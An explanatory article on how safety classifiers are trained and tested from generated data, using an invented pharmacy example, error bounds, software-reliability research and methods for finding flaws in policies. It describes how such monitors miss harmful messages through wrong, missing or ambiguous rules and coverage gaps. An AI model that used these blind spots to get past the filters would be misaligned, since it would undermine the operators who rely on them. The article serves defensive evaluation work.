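# Testing a safety classifier when its training data and test data come from the same policy document

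## How a written policy becomes a classifier and its test

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text going into or out of an AI system and decides whether to block it. A company that runs a chatbot might use one classifier to screen what users ask and another to screen what the model answers. The classifier is often a small language model trained for this one job, since it has to run on every message without slowing the conversation down.

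A classifier's policy, or specification, is the set of written rules for what it should block and allow. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. A traditional classifier is not given these rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers gather thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, label them under the policy, and train the classifier on them. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

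Many developers now give a language model the policy and have it write the training examples, so each example comes with a label. In several recent systems, the same process also produces a test for the finished classifier. A high score on such a test is evidence that the classifier has learned the policy, but not that the policy is right or complete.

### Measuring a classifier

In an invented example, an online pharmacy has an AI assistant that must not help people get prescription medicines without a prescription. A classifier screens the messages the assistant receives. The pharmacy's developers test the classifier on 1,000 messages labeled "harmful" and 1,000 labeled "harmless". It flags 960 of the harmful messages and 20 of the harmless ones.

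Recall is the share of truly harmful inputs that the classifier flags. If the labels are correct, the pharmacy's classifier has a recall of 960/1,000, or 96%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 20/1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly harmful. The classifier flagged 980 messages in all, so its precision is 960/980, or about 98%.

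A classifier usually produces a score, and developers can trade recall against false positives by choosing the threshold above which it blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. Half of the messages in the pharmacy's test are harmful, a far higher share than in its real traffic. If 100 of every 10,000 real messages are harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate flags 96 of those 100, along with 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision drops to 96/294, or about 33%, so about two out of three blocked messages are harmless.

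A classifier can memorise its training examples, so developers test it on examples it has not seen. The simplest way to get them is a random held-out split, in which developers randomly set aside part of a pool of labelled examples for the test and train on the rest. The test examples are new to the classifier but otherwise resemble the training examples, and the test won't cover any kind of message that is missing from the pool.

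### From rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version of the pipeline. Anthropic designed it to stop people from extracting information about weapons of mass destruction from a chatbot, but the same stages apply to any other subject.

The pipeline starts with two lists of rules, one for harmful categories and one for harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The harmless list in the chemical-weapons constitution is long, ranging from common medications and school chemistry to gardening advice and making a sandwich. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the data generated from this list and found that including it improved robustness by over 40%,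 even though both versions also trained on a fixed collection of ordinary harmless text. They suggest that the extra examples help a classifier identify what falls on the harmless side of the boundary.

Next, a language model, called the generator, writes examples for the categories on both lists. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because an ordinary chatbot would decline much of the work. The generator first writes queries that span the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The instruction given to the generator determines each message's label before the message is written, so nobody has to read and label it afterward. For example, if the instruction is to write a request that falls under a forbidden category, the request is labeled "harmful".

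The developers then use language models to create more examples by paraphrasing the existing ones, translating them and changing the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The rewrites change the wording but not the meaning, so each variant keeps the original example's label.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and filtering removes these failures. A refusal left among the harmful answers would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. Another language model, given a prompt, finds and removes the refusals.

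Anthropic then fine-tuned one language model to judge users' inputs and another to judge outputs. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can cut off a harmful answer partway through. To keep the classifiers from blocking too much, Anthropic also added harmless queries to the training data that it says came from a contractor rather than from the constitution.

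The last stage is testing, and Sharma and colleagues advise developers to update the constitution regularly as evaluations expose weaknesses. In early experiments, they reduced false positives by finding categories that a classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless list and retraining. Anthropic's tests included human attackers and real traffic as well as generated prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the design of the classifiers but still trained them on synthetic data from a constitution.

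### One policy for training and testing

Once developers can generate labelled examples from a policy, they can use them for testing as easily as for training. IBM Research offers tools for both. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a file format in which an organisation lists, for each risk, what a reply may and cannot contain. One sample policy covers minors who want beer in a country where adults may drink. Replies may give the legal drinking age but cannot include ways around an age check. A second sample, for a place that prohibits alcohol, rules out any information about alcoholic drinks, including recipes that use them.

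The file drives a pipeline of five stages:

1. A language model writes prompts that try to draw out a forbidden reply, with a few seed examples as a guide.
2. The software removes near-duplicates.
3. A second model, Granite Guardian, keeps only the prompts that count as unsafe under the policy.
4. A language model writes a safe reply to each prompt, following the list of permitted content.
5. Granite Guardian discards any reply that is unsafe.

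Baracaldo and colleagues offer the method as a way "to train, assess or red team a model". Red teaming means having people try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses; here, generated prompts replace the people. The policy sets the standard at every stage except the removal of duplicates, so the filters can catch examples that stray from the policy but can't catch mistakes in the policy itself. People have to catch those before generation starts. In IBM's trial, reviewers from law, cybersecurity and AI research cut 102 draft policies to 80, largely by removing overlaps.

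*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes the same arrangement on a much larger scale. Its constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and the developers finalized it before they generated any data. For each harmful subcategory, the generator writes harmful prompts and harmless versions that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the intent. A judge model checks records against the constitution and rewrites those that depart from it. This process produced 1,259,451 records: 1,227,290 for training, 21,710 for evaluation and 10,451 for the test.

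Astroware's developers kept each prompt on the same side of the training-test split as its twin, its variants and its translations. A random split could have put a translated copy of a training prompt in the test set, which could inflate the score. The developers deliberately used the same constitution for both sides of the split. They borrowed phrasing from public datasets but did not let those datasets change the boundary between safe and unsafe. They also reported results on seven public benchmarks made by other groups, although the training portions of some of those benchmarks had supplied phrasing for the generated prompts.

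*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts from much less, training a classifier from a task description and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. A generator writes 1,000 training examples per task. One model then argues for each example's label to two model judges, and the pipeline keeps the example only if both come to agree with the label. Mazza and Levi built two tests for each of four tasks. They generated the first by "a procedure similar to the generation of the training data", using new starting points, and a person checked every example. People curated the second test.

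Mazza and Levi's best classifier did better on the generated test than on the other test in three of the four tasks. It scored 99% against 89% at recognising health advice, and 98% against 87% at enforcing a rule about employees' locations. Some of the difference may be due to the generated examples being easier, rather than to the shared origin of the training and test data, because GPT-4.1, which they did not train on their data, showed gaps at least as wide on the same two tasks (97% against 85%, and 97% against 82%).

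A variation on the method also holds back part of the policy. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for the bank Capital One that applies whatever policy its user supplies. Before generating any data, they set aside 20 categories of input so that the test would use policies unfamiliar to the classifier. This fairly tests whether the classifier can apply a new rule. However, the test examples went through the same generation stages as the training examples, including the stage that decides the correct verdict. Human annotators checked the quality of those verdicts.

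### Why developers generate the data

The first reason is that suitable examples are scarce. Public datasets rarely match a particular organisation's rules. Baracaldo and colleagues had trouble finding any data on how an assistant should talk about its owner's competitors, and one public dataset they examined had fewer than ten examples on child safety.

Labelling by hand is also slow and expensive. If a developer has thousands of hand-labelled examples and changes a rule in the policy, they must find and relabel every example the change might affect, then retrain the classifier. With a generator, they can edit the policy and run the pipeline again. Sharma and colleagues count this ease of updating among the main advantages of their method, because new threats require new rules.

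A model that reads the policy each time it judges a message doesn't need training data for that policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in October 2025. It reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform the model, and that reasoning about a policy for every message takes time and computing power. OpenAI itself used small, fast classifiers to select content for this slower review, so labelled examples are still in demand.

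A developer with no real examples for training also has none for testing, and the generator can produce both sets in a single run.

### The pharmacy's policy

The invented pharmacy has no records of people trying to get medicines improperly, so its developers write a policy of eight rules and give it to a generator.

Four rules allow questions about side effects, refills of an existing prescription, prices and delivery, and how to see a doctor about a new prescription. Three block harmful requests for help with finding sellers who do not ask for a prescription, forging or altering a prescription, and inventing symptoms to get one from a doctor. The eighth blocks questions about what to do when a prescription runs out while travelling, because its author worried that people would use travel as an excuse.

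The generator writes 1,250 messages for each rule, including paraphrases and translations, or 10,000 in all. The developers randomly set aside a fifth of the messages under each rule for testing and train the classifier on the other 8,000. This random held-out split contains 2,000 test messages, and the 1,000 "harmful" ones include 250 questions from travellers.

Those 250 labels are wrong. A traveller who has run out of blood-pressure tablets needs to know how to reach a local doctor or get an emergency supply, and a pharmacy's assistant should help. An example's specification label is the one the written rules give it, which for these questions is "block". Its intended label is the one it should have, given the purpose behind the rules, which here is "allow". A specification error is a case where the two labels differ because a rule is wrong, missing or ambiguous.

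The policy's second error is an omission. No rule covers buying medicine in another person's name, for instance by ordering on a relative's prescription. Messages that fall under no rule count as allowed, so the specification label for these messages is "allow", although the intended label is "block". The generator works through the policy rule by rule, so it writes no messages of this kind for training or the test.

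Real customers do send these messages. Of every 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful, split evenly among the four harmful categories, so 25 come from people trying to buy in someone else's name. Another 200 of the 10,000 come from travellers whose prescriptions have run out.

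## What a test made from the policy can and cannot measure

The pharmacy's developers need to know how often the classifier will treat a real customer wrongly. Their test measures how often it departs from the policy on generated messages. The two rates can differ because some of the policy's labels are wrong and some real messages are unlike the generated ones.

### The test's error rate and the real one

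Let f be the classifier's verdict on a message, S the specification label and H the intended label, each either "block" or "allow". Let G be the distribution of generated messages and D the deployment distribution, the mix of messages the classifier receives in real use. A random held-out split estimates P_G(f ≠ S), the probability that the verdict differs from the policy's label on a message drawn from G, because its messages are a random sample from G and carry the labels S. The pharmacy cares about P_D(f ≠ H), the probability that the verdict on a real message differs from the intended label.

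Suppose that on some message f equals S and S equals H. Then f equals H. So the classifier can be wrong about a message only if it departs from the policy there, or the policy departs from its purpose there, or both. The probability that at least one of two things happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, which gives an upper bound:

P_D(f ≠ H) ≤ P_D(f ≠ S) + P_D(S ≠ H)

The same step works from the other two sides. If S differs from H, then f must differ from at least one of them, so P_D(S ≠ H) ≤ P_D(f ≠ S) + P_D(f ≠ H). If f differs from S, then H must differ from at least one of them, so P_D(f ≠ S) ≤ P_D(f ≠ H) + P_D(S ≠ H). Solving both for P_D(f ≠ H) gives a lower bound, and the whole result is:

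|P_D(S ≠ H) − P_D(f ≠ S)| ≤ P_D(f ≠ H) ≤ P_D(f ≠ S) + P_D(S ≠ H)

With only two labels, the real error rate is below the upper bound when the classifier sometimes disagrees with the policy where the policy's label is wrong, because its verdict then matches the intended label. If a classifier follows the policy perfectly, P_D(f ≠ S) is zero, so the two bounds are equal and its error rate is the policy's own, P_D(S ≠ H).

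The test does not directly measure the quantities in these bounds, for two reasons. First, it estimates disagreement with the policy on G, while the bounds use disagreement on D. If the generator never writes the kinds of message that make up 10% of real traffic, the test gives no evidence about how the classifier behaves on them. Even if the other 90% looks exactly like the generated messages, P_D(f ≠ S) could be almost ten percentage points higher than the test suggests.

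More test data of the same kind does not help measure the other gap, P_D(S ≠ H). Imagine two pharmacies with the same policy, generator and classifier. The owners of the first want exactly what the policy states, so P_D(S ≠ H) is zero there. The owners of the second want the assistant to help travellers who have run out of tablets, which makes P_D(S ≠ H) positive. Both pharmacies get the same test messages, labels and classifier verdicts, so no calculation on the test data could show which one has the gap.

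A larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how well the classifier agrees with S. If the classifier flags 95% of 1,000 messages labelled "harmful", the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. At the same rate on 100,000 such messages, it would be about 0.14 points.

A person who reads the test messages can add information about H, because that person may know what the rules are for. But a check like the one Mazza and Levi arranged for their generated tests adds this information only if the checker judges each example by the purpose of the task, since comparing the example with the written description applies S again.

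### Scoring the pharmacy's classifier twice

In the pharmacy's first test, the classifier had a false positive rate of 2%. At that rate it would block far too many ordinary customers, so the developers raised the threshold. The classifier now flags 95% of what the policy bans, 5% of attempts to buy in another person's name, and 0.1% of everything else.

In one winter month the assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The mix differs somewhat from the year-round figures given earlier. Of the harmful requests, 300 are attempts to buy in someone else's name, and the other 700 fall under the policy's three sound blocking rules. Few customers are travelling, so only 500 ask what to do about a prescription that has run out on a trip.

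| Requests | Number | Policy's label | Intended label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the three covered categories | 700 | block | block | 665 |
| Harmful, buying in another person's name | 300 | allow | block | 15 |
| Travellers' questions | 500 | block | allow | 475 |
| All others | 98,500 | allow | allow | 98.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | | | 1,253.5 |

(The half arises because these are expected numbers.)

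The policy bans 1,200 of the requests, and the classifier flags 1,140 of those. Recall is therefore 95% under the policy's labels, and precision is 1,140/1,253.5, or about 91%. The classifier flags 680 of the 1,000 requests that are harmful under the intended labels, so recall under those labels is 68% and precision is 680/1,253.5, or about 54%.

The classifier departs from the policy on 173.5 requests (0.17%), and the policy departs from its purpose on 800 (0.80%). The real error rate must therefore lie between 0.63% and 0.97%, and it is 0.89%, or 893.5 requests. The classifier followed the policy in 760 of those cases. Training it to follow the policy perfectly would only reduce the errors from 893.5 to 800.

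An error rate below 1% can be misleading when harmful requests are rare, so recall and precision are more useful here. Both also depend on the season. In the year-round mix, 100,000 requests include 2,000 travellers' questions and 250 attempts to buy in another person's name, and the same classifier would have a recall of 72.5% and a precision of about 27%. By the policy's labels, precision would appear to rise from 91% to 96%, because blocking a traveller always counts as a success under the policy.

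Suppose the developers then discover both errors. They change the eighth rule to allow travellers' questions, add a ninth against buying in another person's name, generate new data and retrain. The new classifier flags 95% of requests in all four harmful categories and 0.1% of everything else. In the winter month it would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and block 99 harmless ones. By the intended labels, its recall is 95% and its precision about 91%.

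The new classifier does worse than its predecessor on the old test. That test labels 1,000 messages "harmful", but 250 of them are travellers' questions, which the new classifier rightly lets through. It flags about 713 of the 1,000, so its measured recall falls from 95% to 71%. The new classifier also catches people who order on a relative's prescription, but the old test contains no such messages, so its score doesn't reflect this. A company that released new versions only if they matched the old score would reject this one.

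### What the score is good for

In engineering, verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification meets the need. NASA's software handbook describes validation as making sure that "the right behaviors have been defined". A test made from the policy is a form of verification.

Pretschner and Philipps (2005) describe a close parallel in *Methodological Issues in Model-Based Testing*. In model-based testing, engineers write a formal description of a program's intended behaviour, called a model, and software derives test cases from it. Some engineers also generate the program itself from the same model. Testing normally compares two separate things, intended behaviour and actual behaviour, but here both come from one model. Pretschner and Philipps write that the code "would be tested against itself". They find that such tests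 can still check the code generator and the model's assumptions about the hardware and software around the program.

A safety classifier's training process corresponds to the code generator. Training can fail for many ordinary reasons, such as too few examples, a bad threshold or a base model that is too small, and a test made from the policy catches these failures. If the pharmacy's classifier flagged only 60% of the generated messages about forging prescriptions, its developers would know that it had not learned a rule they care about. They could draw that conclusion even if the rest of the policy had flaws, as long as they were confident in that rule.

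The test is also useful for comparing versions of the classifier. If the developers switch to a smaller model to save money and recall on the same 1,000 messages drops from 95% to 88%, the new version is worse at catching the violations in the test. The comparison is fair as long as the policy does not change between versions.

Scores for each rule are more informative than the total. The pharmacy's test has 250 messages for each of the four blocking rules, and an overall recall of 95% could mean 99% on finding sellers, 99% on forgery, 97% on travellers and 85% on invented symptoms. The 85% is accurate to about four or five points either way, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap, and the developers know where to add examples. A weak score can occasionally hint that the rule is bad. For example, a classifier built on a general language model might have trouble learning to block travellers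 because the model's earlier training favours treating their messages as harmless. But a good rule can also be hard to learn, so somebody has to read the messages to find out whether the rule is wrong.

Pretschner and Philipps's preferred remedy is to build two separate models from the requirements, one for the program and one for the tests, although they note this is the most expensive arrangement. *One Evaluation of Model-Based Testing and its Automation* (2017) provides some evidence that the extra work exposes bad requirements. It reports that test suites based on a model detected significantly more requirements errors than suites written by hand from the requirements, but that using a model made no difference to the number of programming errors detected.

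### Four faults and a second generator

An easier option is to keep the one policy and have a different language model write the test. Whether this helps depends on which of four possible faults makes the pharmacy's classifier fail its customers.

A wrong rule mislabels the messages it covers, as the eighth rule does with travellers' questions. A second generator given the same eight rules would write its own travellers' questions and also label them "block", so the two datasets would agree.

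If the policy has no rule against a kind of harmful message, such as one about ordering medicine on a relative's prescription, those messages get the default label, "allow". The second generator also works through the rules one by one, so it is unlikely to write such a message. If it did, the correct label under the policy would still be "allow".

When a rule is ambiguous, the generator picks one reading by writing examples that follow it. The pharmacy's policy allows questions about refilling "an existing prescription", but it's unclear whether that includes a prescription that expired last month. If the generator counts it as existing, expired prescriptions will be treated as refillable in both the training and test messages. The classifier learns this convention and scores well on it, although nobody at the pharmacy chose it. A second generator could reveal the problem if it used the other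 reading, because the classifier would then fail on its messages.

A coverage gap is a flaw in the examples, not in the rules. The pharmacy's rule against forging prescriptions is sound, but its generator might write only complete, polite sentences, while some customers type fragments and use slang names for drugs. The classifier may not have learned to apply the rule to such messages. A test set from a second generator that writes differently might include a few of them, and the classifier's score would drop.

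A missing rule usually produces a coverage gap too, because a generator that follows the rules will not write messages about what they omit. Adding more varied messages would not be enough, because they would be labeled "allow" until somebody added the rule.

A second generator can expose ambiguous rules and coverage gaps only if it interprets the policy and writes messages differently from the first. Finding wrong or missing rules requires reviewing the policy itself.

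### Programs written from one specification

Software engineers have studied how often people working separately from the same document make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from one specification without consulting each other. All the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs failed independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on one input in a million.

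Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program.

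Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently (roughly 126, going by the paper's test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

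Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment and corrected. But their method could not have revealed a wrong requirement, because the gold program implemented the same requirements. A student who followed a mistaken requirement would have matched the gold program and passed.

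The result drew strong objections, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, a small problem, classroom programmers and too few acceptance tests, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with rules for isolating the teams and protocols for communicating with them.

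Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They found no evidence that the UCLA study offered as a counterexample had tested independence. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, had since tested independence on 20 other programs and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson added that if programmers are prone to certain errors, the people who construct the test data are probably prone to them too.

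*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives each side some support. Bishop points out that the anti-missile problem combines many conditions with a logical "or", which can hide, and later reveal, errors in all the programs at the same time. The problem may therefore be close to a worst case for shared failures. He also reports that later experiments with stricter procedures produced fewer shared faults, although some remained.

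In most of the early experiments in Bishop's review, specifications were the major cause of shared faults, mainly because they were incomplete or ambiguous. In one project, which produced three programs to shut down a nuclear reactor, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained and 10 of them were specification faults, so testing had removed most of the coding errors but few of the specification faults.

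In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program from the same requirements. Every fault found by comparing the programs came from an omission or ambiguity in those requirements. Five of these faults occurred in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently. Two occurred in two of the three programs, enough to outvote the correct one. The comparison would not have revealed a misreading shared by all three teams. A second generator could help the pharmacy in the same limited way, by exposing differences in how the two generators interpret the policy.

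Human teams also have the advantage that they ask questions. In the NASA experiment, each team sent the coordinator an average of 150 questions about the specification. Under the stricter procedures, the coordinator sent corrections to every team. A generator that receives a rule and an instruction to write 1,250 messages will normally write them without asking about the rule.

Two experiments from 2026 replaced the programmers with language models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, and a few failed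 because the specification was ambiguous about angles. Redundancy still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs that voted.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. When three programs came from the same model, voting achieved 27% of the reliability gain it would have achieved if the programs failed independently. This rose to 44% when the programs came from different models. Changing the prompt made little difference.

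Writing programs is a different task from writing example messages, so these percentages don't apply directly to safety data. Still, they suggest that the pharmacy would gain little from prompting its original generator differently, and more from using another company's model. If the second generator's messages lowered the classifier's score, the developers would have a specific problem to investigate. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence, since both generators' messages may reflect the same misreading of a rule.

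### Whether a policy can be wrong

A company might reply that its policy cannot contain errors, because the policy defines "harmful" just as the rules of football define "offside". IBM's two sample policies on alcohol set different limits, and neither is mistaken. On this view, S and H are the same label, so P_D(S ≠ H) is zero by definition, and the test score can differ from the real one only because of coverage gaps.

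The position has practical merits because people disagree about harm, and a written rule gives customers and regulators something to check a decision against. An "intended label" could be just the opinion of whoever reviewed the policy.

The reply is largely right about rules that the people in charge considered and adopted. The pharmacy's owners could have weighed the travellers' case and decided to turn them all away to stop the few who lie. "Block" would then be the intended label, and an outsider who found it harsh would be disagreeing with the owners' decision, which wouldn't show that the label was an error. In the example, however, the eighth rule is an error by the owners' own standard. They want to stop people getting medicines without a prescription, and a traveller who asks how to find a local doctor is trying to get a prescription properly.

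Missing rules are harder to fit into this view. Nobody at the pharmacy decided to allow orders on a relative's prescription. Those messages get the label "allow" only by default, and with the opposite default they would get the label "block" under the same eight rules. If choosing a default counted as deciding every case in advance, adding the ninth rule could only be a change of mind, never a correction. But developers such as Sharma and colleagues treat the weaknesses that testing exposes in a constitution as flaws to correct.

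The software industry had a similar argument decades ago. *Software requirements: are they really a problem* describes a school of thought that held that requirements are "correct by definition" and programmers should not question them. This view lost supporters as the industry gained experience, because the systems built this way "tend to be seriously deficient".

When a rule is ambiguous, the policy doesn't define the correct label. Two generators can both follow the sentence about existing prescriptions and give opposite labels to a request from someone whose prescription has expired. The policy's owners may never have considered expired prescriptions, in which case those requests have no intended label until the owners choose one. Until then, a high score on those requests means only that the classifier has learned the generator's choice.

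## Checking the policy itself for errors

Developers can look for wrong, missing and ambiguous rules before they generate any data. Three checks help, and it makes sense to run the ones that take the least effort first. None of them finds a coverage gap, because nothing in the policy's text shows that one exists.

### Comparing the policy with outside lists

The easiest check is to compare the policy with other people's lists of harms. For each harm listed, the developers write down which rule covers it, why it doesn't apply, or that the policy omits it.

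MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, publishes a short list of 12 hazard categories, ranging from violent crimes to privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 types of risk. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), these come from eight government frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. The longest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has over 1,700 risks according to its *Repository Update* (2025). One of the lists it added that year comes from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Incident reports are especially useful because they can include harms that no policy writer foresaw.

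*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives an example of the record to keep. Its classifier groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories, and a table shows where each hazard went. The text also explains that one category is broader than its AILuminate counterpart and that the classifier leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still unstable.

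Developers who check a policy against a broad category can miss a gap. AILuminate places drug crimes, such as unlawfully using regulated substances, under "nonviolent crimes". The pharmacy's developers could mark this as covered, since three of their rules already block ways of getting medicines illegally. The law on prescriptions is more specific. A prescription normally names one patient, so developers who went through the law point by point would notice that they have no rule about buying in another person's name.

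The comparison also turns up harms that the owners may choose to leave out. AILuminate has a category for suicide and self-harm, but the pharmacy has no rule about customers who ask what dose would kill them. If the owners decide that a separate filter should handle those messages, they should record that decision so that nobody later assumes this classifier handles them.

Outside lists are better for finding topics than for deciding labels, because their standards serve other purposes. AILuminate accepts medical advice that carries a disclaimer, and its annotators do not judge whether the advice is accurate. A pharmacy that copied this standard would accept advice to take a dangerous dose if the advice carried a disclaimer.

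A list of harms is also unlikely to expose a wrongful ban. The pharmacy's eighth rule, which blocks questions from travellers who have run out of medicine, would have no matching entry, but many good rules that are specific to one business wouldn't either, so a missing entry doesn't show that a rule is wrong. The law might help here too, if the developers check what it permits as well as what it forbids. Some countries let pharmacists give an emergency supply without a new prescription, which is a reason to question the eighth rule.

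IBM's trial shows that even a long list can leave something out. Baracaldo and colleagues had drawn their draft policies from benchmarks, risk frameworks and other outside policies. After the review, a legal expert who had not taken part looked through the approved policies, thought a risk was missing and wrote a policy for it with two colleagues.

### Trying the rules on hard cases

The next check shows whether different readers understand the rules the same way. The developers write messages that are hard to classify, then ask several people and several models from different companies to apply the policy to them independently. Disagreement suggests that a rule is ambiguous or that two rules conflict.

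In a policy that only allows or blocks, two rules conflict when one allows a message and the other blocks it. The pharmacy has four rules of each kind, so its developers have 16 pairs to consider. For example, a traveller who has run out of tablets might ask how to see a local doctor about a new prescription. One rule allows questions about seeing a doctor, but the eighth rule blocks questions from travellers in this position. Vague terms lead to more cases, such as a customer who wants to refill an "existing prescription" that expired last month.

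Long documents have too many pairs of rules to check by hand. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the OpenAI Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They extracted 405 rules, which make over 80,000 pairs, and sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and level of authority. A language model then searched each group for conflicts. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and argue that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

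The model reported 13 conflicts in a search that cost about $56, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a rule requires the assistant to obey local law, and another requires it to tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons, but a local law could forbid telling them. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the whole document and asked for inconsistencies, it reported 16, and the reviewers rejected all of them.

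Having labellers name the rule behind each decision helps reveal errors in the policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two models that applied the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The models cited similar rules when they agreed and different ones when they disagreed. Their disagreements also formed patterns. For example, one model often labelled content as rude when the other labelled it safe, which suggests that the policy should define "rude" more clearly.

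Some disagreements between annotators and the reference labels have nothing to do with the policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some annotators had misunderstood their task and marked an exchange as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, even when the model's reply was safe. Others disagreed with the labels because the policy did not make clear whether deflecting a harmful request was enough. Clearer instructions would help the first group, but only a change to the policy would settle the question about deflection.

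*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a study of content moderation on Reddit, argues against treating ambiguity as a defect, because rules based on principles deliberately leave room for judgment and two moderators can reach different decisions that are both defensible. This may be a good reason for a pharmacy to give its staff some freedom. But a classifier would learn the generator's reading, so the owners should choose a reading themselves.

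Developers can also test a policy's wording on large amounts of text. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote a policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. An automated system labelled the same content under each version, and people reviewed only the items whose labels differed. The researchers then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.9.

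This method finds ambiguous wording but not wrong rules, because a faithful rewrite preserves them. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted a model that could follow any policy, and they describe the wisdom of a policy's decisions as "immaterial to the training process". Whether those decisions are wise matters a great deal to a pharmacy that will use its policy on real customers.

Suppose three of the pharmacy's staff and three models label the hard cases. They split evenly on the expired prescription, so the developers define "existing". They also split on the traveller who wants a local doctor. If the developers ask why the eighth rule exists, they may realise that it is wrong. But they could instead settle the conflict by adding a line that gives blocking rules priority. All six labellers would then agree, but the classifier would keep blocking travellers.

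The eighth rule plainly blocks a traveller's question that only asks what to do about running out of tablets, so it causes no disagreement. Orders on a relative's prescription also cause no disagreement, because everyone who follows the policy allows them by default.

### Stress tests of published specifications

Two studies from 2025 tested AI companies' documents on how their chatbots should behave. These documents cover much more than harmful requests, but they can have the same kinds of faults as a classifier's policy.

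Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to look for faults in model specs. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They also made versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

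Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Disagreement was the larger of the two values' standard deviations in scores across the twelve models. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models points to faults in a specification by checking five OpenAI models' answers against the OpenAI Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little, compared with 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. In some of these cases, the researchers found that a principle of assuming good intentions conflicted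 with safety restrictions.

The judges often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When an objection from any one judge counted as a failure, the failure rate rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The researchers traced most of these disagreements to different readings of the specification. For example, two judges disagreed about whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution at a parent's request breaks a rule about factual accuracy.

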